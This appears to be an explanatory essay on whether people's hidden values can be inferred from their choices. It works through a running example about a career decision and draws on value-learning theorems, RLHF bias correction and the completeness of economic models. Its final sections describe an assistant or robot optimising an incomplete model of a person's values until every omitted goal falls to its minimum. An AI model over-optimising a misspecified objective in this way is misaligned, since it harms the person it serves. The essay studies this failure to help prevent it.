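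Suppose research is the best option on her present list, with a utility of U₀. Reflection divides it into two versions with utilities u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability that she would end up with the first version if she simply chose "research". Ana doesn't know these numbers in advance, but she has probabilities for what they might turn out to be. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions about them:

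- Her present utility equals the average that she expects after reflection, so U₀ = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂]. She can't already expect research to look better or worse once she has thought about it.
- She thinks there is some chance that the two versions will differ in value.

They also assume that q is always strictly between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, reflection that costs nothing always has a positive expected value. The proof is short. The larger of two different numbers is greater than any average of them that gives both some weight, so

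E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂] = U₀.

For example, suppose research is worth 6.5 to Ana. She thinks there is a 50% chance that reflection will reveal two equally likely versions of it, worth 8 and 5, and a 50% chance that it will reveal no difference. If she finds the two versions, she will choose the one worth 8. Reflection therefore gives her 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 7.25 on average, a gain of 0.75.

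The gain depends on whether she can choose between the versions. If an employer will decide whether she publishes her results, discovering that she cares about publishing doesn't get her the better version. She still faces a gamble worth 6.5, and the discovery helps only if it makes her prefer some other option.

Reflection also takes time. London and Mohseni show that, if each round of reflection brings a smaller expected gain than the last, people should continue until they would give up more for the next round than they expect to gain from it. If Ana expects gains of 0.75, 0.3 and 0.1 from three rounds, and gives up 0.2 for each, she should stop after two.

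Reflection can sometimes resolve a conflict between values without settling how much each one counts. Teaching scores 6 for interest and 4 for status, and research scores 5 and 8, so Ana can't choose between them without weighting the two values. But she may realise that only some research posts involve working with students. If research with students scores 7 and 8.5, it beats teaching on both values. London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery has a positive probability as long as the person's beliefs do not rule it out, but it is not guaranteed.

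They conclude that rational people should often examine their values before maximising utility. This is good advice for someone like Ana who suspects that her list is incomplete. It can't prompt her to reflect if she has no such suspicion, because the theorem assumes that she already thinks reflection might reveal a difference.

### Discovering values or changing them

All these calculations of the value of learning treat Ana's values as something she could discover. The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that people use pleasant and unpleasant feelings as evidence about what they value, just as they use what they see as evidence about the world. If Ana feels a thrill whenever colleagues praise her, she should become more confident that she values their respect.

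Feelings can have other causes, and people allow for this too. Suppose Ana feels elated after a lecture. She thinks that enjoying status and drinking a lot of coffee would each have been enough to cause this, and that nothing else could have. Before the lecture, she gave each a probability of 0.5 and considered them independent. Her elation raises the probability that she enjoys status to 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. If she then remembers that she drank four cups of coffee, that probability falls back to 0.5, because the coffee explains the elation by itself.

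This suggests how people could notice goals they had been unaware of, since an unexplained feeling gives them a reason to look for its cause. But Ana can't identify the cause from the feeling alone, and she can only weigh explanations she has thought of.

One reader of the proposal objected that people who try something new learn about the thing, not about their values. The reader also argued that if someone stops caring about what she used to love, her values have changed, rather than that she has discovered what they always were. People sometimes describe their own lives this way, saying they used to care deeply about something and no longer do.

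Another reader doubted that there is always a fact to discover about what a person values. Suppose someone loves singing but gets nothing out of it while she is ill. She could conclude that illness distorts her feelings about singing, or that she only values singing when she is healthy, and her feelings fit both descriptions. Wentworth replied that uncertainty of this kind is normal and doesn't make an idea useless. In a simple statistical model of a gas, we could infer the temperature only approximately even if we knew the speed of every particle, yet temperature still helps us make predictions. He and Lorell also accept that there may be no "real values" behind people's feelings, but their main claim is that people reason as though there were.

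Whether a person's values change matters a great deal for decision theory. Suppose public research is worth 8 to Ana now, but she expects to stop caring about status within ten years, after which it will be worth 5. If we average the two numbers, we are compromising between what she wants now and what she will want later, rather than estimating one unknown value, and we have to decide how much each should count. London and Mohseni's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Ana doesn't already expect her valuation to fall. They say that it concerns people who specify their existing commitments more precisely, not people whose preferences are transformed.

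In 1974 Hans Witsenhausen considered a simpler policy for people whose preferences may change. Under this policy, they choose as if their present preferences will last, and reconsider at each new decision. Ana wouldn't need to predict her future values, but she might sign a ten-year research contract and later have to pay to leave it.

If Ana leaves research for teaching at 35, her choices alone don't show whether she stopped caring about status or discovered that she had never cared about it. Researchers could compare similar people who first tried research at different ages. If people discover fixed values, those who start at 25 should on average judge the work the same way as those who start at 35, given equal experience of it. A difference by age would be evidence that their values change.

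## Can values that people cannot report be recovered from their behaviour?

Ana can't tell anyone about a goal she has never noticed, so an observer would have to infer it from what she does. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. They want AI systems to learn people's goals by watching what people do, because those goals are hard to write down correctly.

Values are hard to recover from behaviour because behaviour depends both on what people value and on how they pursue it, and people forget things, misjudge odds and act on impulse. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. If Ana chooses research when her father will hear about it, she may be seeking his admiration. Or she may want to teach, but the thought of him hearing about her choice flusters her, so she picks whatever sounds impressive.

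More data about a person's behaviour doesn't necessarily help to recover her values. The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines having a table of what she would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes all the practical obstacles, and he thinks it is still unsolved. The table predicts her actions perfectly but doesn't show which of them are mistakes, so a machine that relied on it alone could only copy her, errors included.

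### Values and planners

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a 2018 conference paper, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person's behaviour by a policy π, a complete rule for what she does in every situation, and they explain the policy by two things:

- A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it.
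- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her skill, biases and lapses.

A planner p and a reward function R fit a person if p(R), the policy that the planner produces from R, is her policy π. Any reward function can fit any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

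Three pairs fit everybody. Suppose Ana's policy is to choose research when her father will hear and teaching when he won't. These pairs all produce it:

| | Reward for what she does | Reward for anything else | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent agent | 0 | 0 | Follows the same policy whatever the rewards are |

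The maximiser's rewards are a version of the trivial utility function described earlier. The minimiser wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

This is a worse problem than the arbitrary scale of a utility function, which doesn't affect what Ana prefers, or having too few observations. If she were perfectly rational, we could narrow down her values by watching her in many different circumstances. But all three pairs still fit even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation, as Mindermann and Armstrong assume.

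An AI system that acts for Ana could therefore serve her very badly. Regret measures how much worse the system does, by her values, than the best it could have done. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if we assume nothing about Ana's planner, then whatever the system does, she could have a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

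### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Nobody believes that Ana is a perfect minimiser. Scientists usually rule out such far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and by this measure the far-fetched pairs are very simple.

Suppose that the true account of Ana's values and biases takes 10,000 lines of code. A few more lines apply the planner to the reward function, which gives her policy. A few more turn that policy into the indifferent agent, by telling it to follow the policy whatever the rewards are. If these steps take 20 lines, the indifferent agent needs at most 10,020. In general,

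K(far-fetched pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where K is the length of the shortest program and c is a small number that doesn't depend on the person. The maximiser and the minimiser are just as easy to construct, so the true pair can't be much simpler than any of the three.

The true pair also has an opposite that is about equally simple. To construct it, we negate every reward and change the planner so that it treats each reward as its negative. If Ana loves interesting work and pursues it with ordinary human lapses, an Ana who hates interesting work and pursues what she hates, with the same lapses, would behave in exactly the same way.

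Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the far-fetched ones, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. For example, an account of the business students whose social security numbers affected their bids would have to include how much each student was biased and why the bias was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

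The theorem also requires a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the true pair, but only if they already knew the pair.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers measuring a program's running time as well as its length. The indifferent agent still counts as simple, because it ignores the rewards and only has to run the policy. We could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three far-fetched pairs. But this requirement would probably allow mixtures, such as an agent that is indifferent in half of all situations and a perfect maximiser in the rest.

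### An agent with three buttons

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent called H. There are three buttons, B(0), B(1) and X. H presses B(0) every turn until an outside observer presses X, and then it presses B(1) every turn. If the observer presses X again, H goes back to B(0). H shuts down after a fixed number of turns.

Suppose H runs for ten turns and the observer presses X once, after the fourth. H then presses B(0) four times and B(1) six times. Armstrong gives three natural accounts of what it wants:

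| What H wants | What X does | Successful turns |
|---|---|---|
| To press B(0) | Overrides H's wishes, like forced brain surgery | 4 |
| To press B(1) | Frees H to do what it wants, like a release from annoying social obligations | 6 |
| To press whichever button currently gives it pleasure | Changes which button gives it pleasure | 10 |

All three accounts fit, even though we know everything about how H works. Only the last describes H as fully rational, but that is no reason to prefer it unless we already assume that H makes no mistakes.

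For Ana, her father hearing about her career works like button X. She chooses teaching if he won't hear about it and research if he will. Perhaps she wants to teach and the thought of him overrides that wish. Perhaps she has always wanted to do research, and his interest frees her from a fear of seeming ambitious. Or perhaps she wants his admiration. A friend who believes the first explanation should help her decide without thinking about him. A friend who believes the second should encourage her to do research even if he will never know, and one who believes the third should encourage it only if he will.

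Readers of Armstrong's essay objected that H is too simple to have values. One said that even a thermostat has more going on inside it. Another asked what a retractable pen wants when someone presses its button, and suggested that the question doesn't apply to H. Armstrong replied that H was an example, not a proof, and that many values people haven't examined behave like H, swayed by things that may or may not matter to them.

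The reader with the pen suggested that a reward function describes an agent if the agent works by predicting the results of its actions and picking the best, as a chess program does. This condition excludes H but may not determine what the chess program wants. Armstrong asked whether a program that tries hard to keep its bishops wants to keep them, or wants to win and has a bug that makes it overvalue them. Similarly, the weight Ana gives to her father's admiration could be one of her values or a mistake in how she pursues them.

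### Assumptions about how people err

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions", which they didn't learn from observation, about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. An observer who adopts some of these assumptions can rule out many of the pairs of goals and decision procedures that fit a person's behaviour.

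Machine learning researchers usually assume that people choose the better option most of the time and make random errors. They use the same formula as in the study of people choosing homes, with rewards in place of values, and β again measures how reliable the person is. This works if errors are equally likely in either direction. But suppose people pick a tempting wrong answer over the correct one 75 percent of the time. With β at 1, the formula fits if the wrong answer's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the correct one's. If we assume people are much less reliable and set β at 0.1, the gap grows to 11, still in favour of the wrong answer.

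Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested how much damage this does. They used questions on which people tend to make systematic mistakes. In one famous question, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken former student activist, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. The researchers simulated people who gave the biased answer three times out of four, inferred rewards from their choices, and trained a language model to earn those rewards.

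Before training, the model answered correctly 42.4 percent of the time on the larger of two sets of questions. After training with the same β for every choice, it answered correctly less than 2 percent of the time. Horter and colleagues then had another language model judge how likely each choice was to be biased, and lowered β for the choices it judged more likely to be. With this change, the trained model answered correctly 67.6 percent of the time. In the simple case above, the correct answer gets the higher reward as long as β is more than three times as high for the unbiased choices as for the biased ones.

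The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. Compared with a fixed β, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point for the four it identified less than 55 percent of the time. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because it sometimes mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one.

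The laws of probability show which answer to the Linda problem is wrong. No such law shows whether Ana is wrong to care about her father's admiration, so a judge would first have to form an opinion about that. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's expressed preferences may be paternalistic. They defend it by saying they do so only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally.

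Even a slightly wrong theory of human error can lead to very wrong conclusions about what people value. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on this problem. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a wrong model of how people behave almost always leads to a wrong reward function. Hong and colleagues (2023) showed that, when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred values.

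Schwarzer and colleagues train a system to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples for which the rewards are already known, so they don't have to choose a theory of error. In simulated robotics tasks, this worked even with very poor demonstrations. But the new behaviour has to come from the same kind of source as the examples. To use the method on Ana, we would need examples from people who err as she does and whose values we already know. Researchers can get examples with known rewards by giving people a task, such as driving without hitting obstacles. But these people know what task they are doing, so we may learn little from their mistakes about someone who is pursuing a goal without knowing it.

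Researchers can also focus on one source of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and infers hidden facts about a person from her behaviour. It assumes that both she and the observer know how her surroundings work, and its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents. If Ana's real problem is nerves, a model that allows only for forgetting will wrongly attribute her behaviour to her memory or to a value she doesn't have.

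Another approach assumes that people's biases made good use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that this treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Christiano similarly thinks that a principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, rather than the values we want to recover.

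### Asking people

What people say can help us decide between explanations that fit their choices equally well. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong singles out regret. If Ana says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it", we have a reason to think she erred. If she only regrets how things turned out, she may have chosen well and been unlucky.

People lie, mislead and misjudge themselves. Armstrong notes that asking other people to label which statements are honest would only replace one person's biases with another's. Mindermann and Armstrong add that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

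The problem is more basic for goals Ana is unaware of, because somebody would have to suggest them to her before she could report them. Her regrets don't solve this either. If she regrets turning down a teaching post, she may attribute the regret to the dull work she ended up with and never think of her father.

Armstrong therefore also considers which influences people treat as relevant. He describes three ways to change what someone will pay for a product:

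- She hears a random number first.
- The seller insults or compliments her.
- The seller insults or compliments her, and she knows that the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

Her offer might change by the same amount each time, but Armstrong would call the first change a bias, the last perfectly rational, and the other something in between. He thinks we judge this way because the stories we tell about ourselves explain most of what we do by a few complex emotions, such as shame, joy, pride and embarrassment, and leave out influences like random numbers.

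By this standard, wanting a father's admiration looks much more like a value than a mistake. Armstrong hopes that AI systems trained to recognise such emotions and stories could find unconscious preferences that people would endorse if they knew about them. But he concedes that the stories are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. One reader added that even losing money in a circle of trades would be rational for someone who enjoyed trading. To call the trades a mistake, we have to assume that people don't care about that enjoyment.

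### Values as feelings about concepts

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes defining values by feelings instead of choices. One of his reasons is an experiment in which three-year-olds pointed at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they would get the other one. They often pointed at the fuller tray anyway. A utility function fitted to these choices would assign higher utility to fewer treats, but Sotala presumes that the children weren't happy with the result.

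Sotala's account borrows the distinction between reward and value from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. A reward is what an agent receives now, while the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. Sotala suggests that the brain groups together situations that have led to rewards, forms a concept of them, and attaches a pleasant or unpleasant feeling to it. A person can then value the concept for its own sake, even if the rewards stop.

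Some evidence fits this picture. The feelings that high-school students attached to images of health-related behaviours predicted how often the students engaged in those behaviours. Feelings also spread from one concept to another, as when someone who was attacked on a street becomes afraid at the thought of walking there. They also depend on a creature's needs. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but when they are short of salt they start to want it, even before tasting it and finding that they now like it.

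On this account, a value can be attached to a concept that a person isn't conscious of, so Ana could value her father's admiration without knowing it. Sotala suggests that an AI system could map the concepts in someone's mind and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. For Ana, it might find a warm feeling attached to making her father proud. If she only felt anxious when he was listening, the explanation that she was flustered would be more plausible.

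The proposal still depends on a normative assumption. Wanting and liking involve distinct brain processes, and people can want things they don't like. Sotala focuses on liking because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. If Ana craves her father's approval but gets no pleasure from it, Sotala's definition tends to exclude that approval from her values, although she might disagree.

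Sotala lists other weaknesses of his theory. It isn't specific enough to make new predictions, and it doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. It also wouldn't have predicted that less emotional people tend to judge moral dilemmas more by their consequences. He suggests that when feelings conflict, an AI system could imitate how people reason until one side feels right. But the result may depend on which conflict people consider first.

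### Looking inside the brain

Knowing how someone reaches a decision can also reveal what she wants. Another appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet, which can be explained by either of two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want his money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think she will lose.

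Her reasoning would show whether she wants the money or Bob. She wants the money if she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above one half, and she wants Bob if she estimates that chance from his confidence and calls because it is below one half.

This works only if we can tell which part of Alice's reasoning is about the cards and which is about Bob. In a computer program, we might be able to tell from the variable names, if they mean what they seem to mean, but the brain has no such labels. The neuroscientists who found activity that tracked rewards in monkeys had an advantage because they gave out the juice themselves. If a scan showed that some part of Ana's brain became active whenever she thought of her father, that activity could reflect longing, dread or just memory.

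For some people, there may also be no hidden fact about what they want. We know every step of H's program, yet different accounts of what H wants fit it equally well. A scan could reveal Ana's goal if her brain compares careers by how proud her father would be, much as Alice compares her chances with one half. If hearing from him only switches her from one habit to another, she is more like H.

Wei Dai suggests that much of what people value may not be represented as a utility function anywhere in the brain. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, he notes that people also decide by reinforcement and by adopting social roles. For example, someone who thinks of herself as an academic may simply do what an academic would do. He also thinks that whatever utility function people do have is undefined for some outcomes.

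In a comment on his *Outline of Possible Sources of Values*, Dai lists eight utility functions that one person might be said to have. They include the one her choices reveal, the one she uses in conscious reasoning, the one she uses unconsciously, and the one she would settle on after long thought. Ana might give her father's admiration a lot of weight in her unconscious planning and none in her conscious reasoning. An observer who learned both weights would still not know how much weight she would give it after long thought.

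## When is an approximate model of someone's values good enough?

Nobody can yet find out exactly what Ana values, so any model of her values will be approximate. How accurate it has to be depends on what people do with it. A university that wants to know whether she will accept a post can use any model that predicts her choice, even if it is completely wrong about her reasons. A friend advising her also has to know which choice would be better for her. If an assistant arranges her whole life to score as highly as possible on the model, even one missing goal can leave her worse off than she was without help.

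### Predicting choices

No model can predict choices perfectly from limited information. If two people value the same lottery differently, a model that knows only the lottery has to be wrong about at least one of them. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore compare a model's errors with the smallest errors that any model could make using the same information. They call the result the model's completeness:

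completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

Each E is an average error on data that the researchers held back when fitting the models. E_naive is the error of a crude guess, and E_best is the error of the best possible prediction. A model with a completeness of 0 is no better than the guess, and a model with a completeness of 1 can't be improved without new information. Completeness measures how well a particular theory predicts people's choices, unlike GARP scores, which measure how consistent those choices are with one another.

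Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 179 students in Zurich who had valued 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes. For each lottery, the students gave their certainty equivalent, the lowest sure payment they would prefer to the lottery. The crude guess at a student's answer was the lottery's average payout, and the best possible prediction was roughly the average of the students' answers for that lottery.

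The theory they tested was cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It treats outcomes as gains or losses and replaces each probability p with a weight. For a lottery with two outcomes, the weight of the first is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

where δ and γ are numbers fitted to people's choices. In this case they were about 0.9 and 0.5, so a 5 percent chance counted as about 17 percent and a 95 percent chance as about 80 percent.

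| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| Best possible | 65.58 | 100% |

An earlier version of *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) rated prospect theory 95 percent complete and expected utility theory only 11 percent. The 11 percent figure calls for some caution because the formula for expected utility, as printed, gives the utility of a lottery instead of the sum of money that has that utility. The 2021 version gives no figure for expected utility in its main results, but it reports that prospect theory scores about the same when risk-averse versions of expected utility replace the average payout as the baseline. That would not happen if these versions predicted nearly as well as prospect theory.

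With the numbers fitted in 2021, prospect theory predicts that someone will value a 5 percent chance of £100 at about £11, and a 95 percent chance at about £75. The researchers' version of expected utility theory has trouble matching both values because it assumes that the utility of a sum of money is that sum raised to a single power. That power would have to be about 1.36 to predict £11 and about 0.18 to predict £75. The best compromise in the 2019 version was 0.98, which makes lotteries worth nearly their average payout.

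### Hidden goals and flexible theories

A model can be fully complete and still leave out a goal. Suppose Ana chooses research whenever her father will hear about her job, which happens with one offer in five, and otherwise chooses teaching. Someone who doesn't record whether he will hear can do no better than always predict teaching, which is wrong 20 percent of the time. Random guessing is wrong 50 percent of the time, so the completeness of this model is

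(50 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 100%.

If the data recorded whether he will hear, the lowest possible error would be zero, and the same model's completeness would be (50 − 20) / (50 − 0) = 60%. Without that record, her wish for his admiration looks like random variation in her choices.

A model's completeness also depends on which situations people face. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games. Its completeness was 68 percent for two sets of games and 97 percent for a third. A model of Ana that works well for the jobs she has considered so far may be much worse for other jobs.

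A high score also means less if the theory, like the trivial utility function, could have fitted almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends measuring how much behaviour a theory rules out as well as how well it predicts. Researchers can measure how much a theory rules out by fitting it to invented data, since a theory that fits all of the data rules out very little.

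Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, predicted how the Zurich students valued lotteries using plausible parameter values from earlier research instead of fitting the theories to the students. Prospect theory kept 66 percent of the completeness it had when fitted to the students, and expected utility theory kept 85 percent. A theory in which people dislike being disappointed kept only 3 percent. Einsiedler found that the theories' formulas alone rule out little conceivable behaviour, and that most of what they do rule out depends on the parameter values. Knowing that Ana maximises some utility function may therefore not help us much to predict what she will do unless we also have a good idea of its parameter values.

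### Prediction without a theory of values

With enough data, machine learning can predict choices without starting from a theory of what people want. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a competition in which fairly generic learning systems, trained on 210 pairs of gambles, outperformed psychological theories, but it concludes that psychology will probably still improve predictions. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues blamed slow progress on a shortage of data, and collected more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 decision problems. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used large experiments and machine learning to look for new theories of decision-making as well as better predictions.

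Centaur is a more ambitious attempt, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present as a general model of human cognition. They further trained a language model on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments, aiming to predict human behaviour in any domain.

Critics doubt that this makes it a model of how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur doesn't propose any mechanisms of thought, and that the same method could model data that don't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that merely gives the same answers. Neither objection matters much to a university that only wants to know whether Ana will accept its offer. But even if Centaur predicted all her choices, that alone wouldn't tell us what she values, and neither would Christiano's complete table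 of her behaviour.

Prospect theory can also describe a person's choices without showing whether they come from her values or her beliefs. If a student values a 5 percent chance of £100 at £11, more than its expected value of £5, she may enjoy taking risks, or she may overestimate her chance of winning. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the weights the theory gives to outcomes can be read as people's degrees of belief. It supports this reading by reporting that the weights tend to be closer to the true probabilities when people have seen for themselves how often each outcome occurs. An adviser would want to correct a false belief but might respect a taste for risk, and the student's valuation alone doesn't show which one explains it.

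A model that gets someone's reasons wrong can also stop predicting well when circumstances change. For example, if Ana wants her father to admire her, a model that attributes her choices to a love of prestige would stop predicting them well if he no longer heard about her work.

### Advising someone with an incomplete list of goals

Someone who knows only the goals that Ana can name could still help her become more coherent, for example by pointing out contradictions among her beliefs. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, the philosopher Julia Staffel (2018) argues that this kind of partial improvement is worthwhile because less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of her book, uses the example of an unproven mathematical theorem to illustrate why people need a theory of partial rationality. Most people understandably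 give such a theorem a probability of about 0.5, although the standard ideal seems to rule this out.

In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek describes one of Staffel's results. If someone's degrees of belief are incoherent, there is a small change towards coherence that is guaranteed to make those beliefs more accurate and reduce how much a bookmaker could exploit the person. Konek thinks Staffel's argument from this result needs a small amendment.

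Suppose Ana is considering a job that will turn out to be either research or office work. She gives research a probability of 0.75 and office work a probability of 0.5, which add up to more than 1. She would therefore spend £75 on a ticket that pays £100 if the job is research, and £50 on a ticket that pays £100 if it is office work. If she buys both, she spends £125 and gets back £100, because exactly one ticket wins, so she is certain to lose £25.

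We can measure inaccuracy by taking the difference between each probability and the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't, and adding up the squares:

| Ana's probabilities (research, office work) | Certain loss | Inaccuracy if it is research | Inaccuracy if it is office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.50 | £25 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0.65, 0.40 | £5 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | £0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

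Some ways of becoming more coherent are better than others. If she lowers both probabilities by 0.1, her beliefs become more accurate whatever happens. If she lowers only the probability of research, she can make her beliefs fully coherent, but they will be less accurate if she gets research.

None of this accounts for missing goals. Suppose Ana's alternative is a guaranteed teaching job, the real chance of research is 0.5, and her father will hear the result. The utilities she can name are 0.7 for teaching, 1 for research and 0 for office work. With her original beliefs, she values the uncertain post at 0.75 and takes it. After lowering both probabilities by 0.1, she values it at 0.65 and chooses teaching.

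Improving her beliefs may not have improved her decision. If she would endorse the goal of winning her father's admiration, the uncertain post is still worth 0.8, and the change in her beliefs has left her 0.1 worse off. If she would reject that goal, the post is worth only 0.5, and she is 0.2 better off.

Economists know this kind of problem from the theory of the second best. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Similarly, Ana's overconfidence can make up for a goal she has left out, so correcting only the overconfidence can harm her. *Unsettled Thoughts* includes a chapter on approximating several norms at once and an appendix on conflicting ideals, but the result Konek describes concerns beliefs, not missing goals.

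The example doesn't refute Staffel's claim that less irrational beliefs are generally a better guide. Over many decisions, Ana's mistakes about probability won't usually compensate for the goals she has left out. But they could regularly do so if the missing goal causes the mistakes. Perhaps she overestimates her chances of research because she wants to bring her father good news. If a friend talks her out of the overconfidence without noticing where it comes from, her wish for her father's admiration may no longer influence her decision.

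### When advice can be approximate

An adviser who suspects that Ana cares about her father's admiration doesn't always need to know how much. Suppose her father will hear the result, and that this adds between 0 and 0.6 to the value of research. If the chance of research is below about 0.44, teaching is better whatever the exact figure, and if the chance is above 0.7, research is better. The adviser needs a more precise figure only when the chance is between those two values. The loss from a mistake also varies within that range. If the figure is really 0.6, Ana loses 0.1 by choosing teaching when the chance of research is 0.5, but about 0.4 when it is 0.69.

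Such ranges can lead to bad advice if the adviser considers each decision separately. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone whose probability for an event ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet pays her £1.40 if the event happens and costs her £1 if it doesn't, and another bet does the reverse. Each bet looks good at some probabilities in the range and bad at others, so it seems permissible to refuse both. But by accepting both she would gain 40p for certain.

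A range also doesn't help if the adviser has never considered that Ana's father matters. In that case, her inconsistencies can be useful evidence. People's judgements can change with how someone describes their options. For example, they favour a policy more when told that 600 out of 1,000 people will survive than when told that 400 will die. The textbook suggests that each description draws attention to a different feature of the same outcome, because people rarely consider every feature at once.

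An adviser could therefore describe each post to Ana in different ways, sometimes mentioning what she would do all day and sometimes whom she would tell about it. If she prefers teaching after the first description and research after the second, something about telling people may matter to her. She could remove the contradiction by calculating from her list of goals, but then she would lose a clue that the list is incomplete. It is better to look for an explanation first, although the explanation might be nerves.

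### Optimising an incomplete model

Ana can ignore bad advice based on a model of her values, and such advice affects only one decision at a time. The model can do more damage if someone keeps changing her life to raise the score the model gives it.

Suppose she has 100 hours a month to divide between her work (x) and other people (y). The true value of a month to her is

√x + √y, with x + y = 100,

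but she has never noticed how much company matters to her, so her model includes only √x. She now spends 40 hours on work and asks an assistant to improve her schedule:

| Hours of work | Hours with others | Score on the model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 6.32 | 14.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.75 | 14.07 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

At first the model gives good advice, because an extra hour of work is worth more to her than the hour of company it replaces. Beyond 50 hours of work, the extra hour is worth less than the company, and beyond 60 she is worse off than when she started. But the model's score keeps rising, and the schedule with the highest score leaves her with no company. The model is equally incomplete throughout, so whether it is good enough depends on how far the assistant follows it.

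Leaving out a goal can also be harmless. If the true value were x + 0.5y, spending all 100 hours on work would be best, and an assistant whose model left out company would still find that schedule.

### When does an omission become disastrous?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when leaving some of a person's values out of a robot's objective does unlimited damage. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent her from having more of everything. The robot gradually changes the world until its score on that objective is as close as possible to the maximum.

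Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the robot could reduce it to get slightly more of something in its objective. Ana's time with other people fell to zero for this reason, but her value never fell below 10 because those hours could not go below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns attributes that can fall very far, as a bank balance can fall far into debt. Suppose that for every level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. They prove that this condition is equivalent to the following guarantee. For any u and any continuous objective that rises with each attribute it includes, optimising that objective will bring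 the person's utility down to u or lower, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

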